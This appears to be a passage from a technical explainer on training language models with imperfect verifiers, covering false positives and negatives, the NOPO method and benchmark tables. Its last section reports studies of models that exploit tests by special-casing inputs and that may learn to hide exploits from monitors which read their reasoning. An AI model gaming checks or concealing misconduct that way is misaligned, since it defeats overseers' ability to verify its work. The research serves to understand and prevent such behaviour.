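In the search experiments, penalties fell on good steps inside wrong answers. A faulty verifier makes this problem worse because it mislabels whole answers. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each kind of mistake its own error rate. The distinction matters because training only on successes teaches the model to imitate wrong answers that the verifier accepted, while penalties teach it to avoid right answers that the verifier rejected.

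### One hundred samples and two faulty checkers

Suppose a model answers 100 times and 30 answers are right. A lenient checker accepts all 30, but also accepts 20 of the 70 wrong answers. A strict checker accepts nothing wrong, but rejects 10 of the 30 right answers. Each rule then makes this many mistaken updates:

| Rule | Lenient checker: updates | Lenient checker: mistaken | Strict checker: updates | Strict checker: mistaken |
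|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training | 50 | 20 (40%) | 20 | 0 |
| Negative-only | 50 | 0 | 80 | 10 (12.5%) |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |

These counts exaggerate the difference between the rules. On fresh samples, positive-only and negative-only training produce the same average update, even when the checker makes mistakes. Both raise the share of answers that the checker accepts, whether or not those answers are right.

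In the four-answer example, suppose the checker wrongly accepts D. Positive-only training then rewards D along with A and B, and D's logit rises by an average of 0.06 per sample. Negative-only training penalises only C, a wrong answer, yet D's logit still rises by an average of 0.06 because D gains some of the probability that C loses. With a correct checker, D's logit would have fallen by 0.03. Failing to penalise a false positive therefore does the same damage, on average, as rewarding it.

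The rules differ more in how training ends. Once C has disappeared, negative-only training stops, but positive-only training continues and may settle on D. Filtered training on a fixed set of samples has a clear limit. A model that perfectly reproduced the lenient checker's 50 accepted answers would be right 60% of the time, twice its starting rate.

The share of mistaken updates also depends on how hard the prompt is. False positives do the most harm to filtered training when prompts are hard. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and the model is right only 2% of the time, the checker accepts about 10 wrong answers and two right ones out of 100 samples, so more than 80% of the answers the model learns to imitate are wrong. Penalties suffer most from false negatives, which are more common when prompts are easy. If a checker rejects 10% of right answers and the model is right 95% of the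 time, about 9.5 right answers and five wrong ones out of 100 receive penalties, so about two thirds of the penalties are mistaken.

### Random mistakes and mistakes a model can learn

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In mathematics, rule-based checkers, which compare final answers by fixed rules, rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of differences in notation such as 0.5 for 1/2. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. Language models used as verifiers tend to be more lenient. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based checker. The mathematics experiments therefore probably mislabelled more of the samples marked wrong, which penalties use, than of the samples marked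 right, which filtered training uses. Penalties still did well in many of these experiments.

If mistakes are random, their effect on the average update is simple. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. For a model with a true success rate $p$, the average reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p.$$

The average update is then the correct one multiplied by $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. In the example, $J$ is 1 − 20/70 = 0.71 for the lenient checker and 1 − 10/30 = 0.67 for the strict one, so learning slows by about a third in both cases. If $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers.

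Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), false positives often do more damage than false negatives at the same value of $J$, though the difference can be small. With $J$ at 0.3, a programming model scored 14.6 when most mistakes were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, while a model trained without errors scored 20.8.

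Many of the comparisons of penalties and filtering use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but a higher score on this model does not prove that it learned from the rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One possible explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest of the text for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Clipping may also have reinforced behaviour the model already had.

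A checker's mistakes are much more dangerous when they follow a pattern that the model can learn. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its true accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training without this flaw. By contrast, false positives from weak tests for short Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only about 0.2 points.

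False negatives are easier to fix, because a second checker can look at only the rejected answers. TinyV does this with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, and Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues send about 10% of rejections to a small model, estimate how many were mistaken, and use that estimate to correct the size of the updates. With real verifiers, this method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

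### NOPO: learning only from proven failures

For many tasks, a check can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program that fails one unit test has a bug, but one that passes two tests may still fail a third. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents NOPO, a method designed for such tasks. It penalises rejected answers and never directly rewards accepted ones.

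#### The loss

For a prompt with $G$ samples, of which the checker accepts $c$, NOPO minimises

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac1G\sum_{\text{rejected}}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is 0.1. The sum adapts an existing method for making a model forget unwanted material. If $s$ is the ratio inside the brackets, the strength of the penalty on an answer's log-probability is

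$$\frac{2s^\beta}{1+s^\beta}.$$

This equals 1 when the answer is as likely as it was at the start. It falls to 0.77 when the answer is 100 times less likely, and to 0.18 when it is ten billion times less likely. A 1,000-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely if each token becomes about 2.3% less likely. The loss also cannot fall below zero, so making a rare failure even rarer soon lowers the loss very little. This avoids the unbounded penalty of naive REINFORCE, although the penalty fades much more slowly than in TOPR.

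The factor $c/G$ is the share of the group that the checker could not prove wrong. In a group of 16 with four accepted answers, each of the 12 rejected answers has a weight of 0.25, for a total of 3. With 12 accepted answers, each of the four rejected ones has a weight of 0.75, again for a total of 3. If the checker rejects all 16, the weight is zero and the prompt drops out of the update, as in GRPO. Xu and colleagues reason that such a group does not show where the probability taken from the failures should go.

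GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives each failure exactly the same weight, $c/G$. NOPO is therefore close to the penalty half of GRPO, plus a gradual fade. It also resembles GRPO-N, which Yao and colleagues developed for reliable verifiers. Like other reweightings, the factor $c/G$ does not change the direction of a prompt's average update on fresh samples, so NOPO can still make wrong answers that pass the check more likely.

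#### Three kinds of checker

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode, with three kinds of incomplete checker:

- Public unit tests checked programs on three sets of coding problems. CodeContests has an average of 1.9 public tests per problem, compared with 12 in the full set, and LiveCodeBench has 2.6 compared with 40.
- A constraint check tested the format and permitted values of solutions to ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matching features to houses. It ignored the clues.
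- The model being trained also served as the verifier for OlympiadBench. A prompt asked it to look for concrete mathematical errors and to accept a solution when in doubt.

The unit tests and the constraint check never reject a correct solution. The model's own verdicts came close, with 96% to 97% of its rejections being justified. The table shows how reliable the checks were on answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B, followed by pass@16 before and after training, all in per cent:

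| Test | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught | Before | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | 64.5 | 87.9 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| CodeContests | 20.7 | 91.3 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.0 | 89.2 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 73.0 | 34.8 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.3 | 12.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

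The prompts in TACO are so hard that only about 6% of the model's programs are right. TACO's tests catch 88% of the wrong programs, but wrong programs are so common that most of the accepted ones are still wrong.

NOPO averaged 52.9% on the five tests, compared with 50.7% for Weighted-REINFORCE and 48.9% for GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 52.1%, 48.8% and 48.3%. NOPO's lead over GRPO was smallest on OlympiadBench, where GRPO did slightly better with the larger model. The checker caught few wrong answers on that test, so NOPO had little to train on.

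#### One answer or hundreds

The main results measure success in 16 attempts, which favours NOPO. With other numbers of attempts, the scores of Qwen3-4B, in per cent, were:

| Method | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
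| NOPO | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

With one attempt per problem, GRPO gained 12.2 points on CodeContests and NOPO gained 1.9, even though a fifth of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. GRPO, which rewards these unreliable successes, was therefore the better choice for a user who wants one answer. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 40 CodeContests problems that the untrained model had failed to solve, and failed on only two that the untrained model had solved.

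Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems in these experiments, but kept the full tests and reference answers hidden during training. They also tested models trained on CodeContests on new problems from three other programming sets. The average pass@16 there was 23.7% before training, and 29.5% after training with NOPO, 27.7% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 23.3% with GRPO. NOPO also reduced the share of accepted CodeContests answers that were wrong, from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO increased it.

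The group weight seems to matter more than the fading penalty. After training on TACO, plain negative-only training averaged 38.7% on new problems, the fading penalty alone 38.5%, and NOPO 41.4%. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that removing prompts with no correct sample helps REINFORCE. However, the group weight does not remove the long-run decline seen in negative-only training. Xu and colleagues monitored the methods that relied mainly on penalties for runaway entropy and used the last checkpoint before it occurred.

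The experiments don't include filtered training, so they don't show how much worse it would do with these checkers. They don't isolate the effect of ignoring accepted answers either, because GRPO also had a KL penalty and divided by the standard deviation. Running GRPO with every positive advantage set to zero would test this more directly.

### When a passing answer hides misconduct

A model can also pass a check by exploiting it, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs without solving the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that such answers cannot be identified from the records of a training run if the verifier is the records' only source of information about correctness. Finding them requires an independent check, such as a person reading a sample of the code.

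Even a perfect filter may not be enough. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with their tests, one of which was deliberately wrong. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model wrote solutions with an added instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It exploited the tests in 28% of its answers.
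2. The researchers chose honest solutions from ten attempts per problem and removed any remaining exploits. They also read many of the 146 solutions they kept, and found two or three exploits that the automatic judge had missed.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions, but without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model exploited the tests significantly more often than before. The post charts the exact rates and describes the result as nearly as much exploitation as ordinary training on exploits alone. A reader objected that this comparison is uneven because the ordinary training had kept the instruction to pass the tests. When the researchers kept that instruction while training on the honest solutions, exploitation fell, as expected with a good filter.

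The reasoning before the code probably explains this result. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The filter checked only the final program, but fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the whole text. Setlur and colleagues' wallet example had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

Training on the same solutions raised exploitation in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already exploited the tests often. In every model, however, removing the instruction led to more exploitation than keeping it, so the effect cannot depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test the explanation more directly, but the researchers did not report such a run. They also think this effect is almost certainly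 not why today's leading models exploit tests.

An outcome filter thus guarantees that the kept answers have good outcomes, but the model can still learn bad habits from them. The problem appeared only when the training prompt was more innocent than the prompt used to generate the answers, so how the samples are produced also matters. The experiment did not test whether penalising the exploits would have prevented the increase.

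#### Dropping exploits or penalising them

*Steering RL Training* compares those two choices, using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw in the test procedure. Without a countermeasure, the trained model exploited the flaw in 79% of its answers, up from almost none before training. The researchers added a monitor to flag exploits. In some runs they dropped flagged samples from the update, and in others they subtracted an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution, which left a flagged exploit with about the same score as an ordinary wrong answer.

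With a perfect monitor, the final rate of exploitation was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with dropping. But under dropping, the number of answers that both solved the problem and tried to interfere with the tests kept growing. The monitor did not flag these because the solutions were correct. Penalising outright exploits may have discouraged interference with the tests even in correct answers. So spreading a penalty over everything in a failed sample may be useful here, although it caused trouble for search agents.

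With less accurate monitors, penalties still prevented exploitation more reliably than dropping flagged samples. One run with penalties ended above 20% exploitation, compared with four runs with dropping. But penalties also fell on honest solutions that the monitor wrongly flagged, and coding accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with dropping at the same monitor accuracy. These results come from one small model and one flaw, with three runs per setting.

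Penalising a model for misconduct that a monitor detects can also teach it to hide the misconduct. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* raises this risk for monitors that read a model's reasoning. A low rate of detected exploits is therefore weak evidence that the penalties worked, unless an independent check also finds few exploits.

The mathematics experiments do not show which rule is safer when a model can misbehave. They measured whether final answers were right and how many problems a model could solve, and a model can improve on both measures while learning to exploit a check elsewhere. A rule that preserves the variety of correct solutions might also preserve a variety of exploits, including ones that no monitor has flagged.
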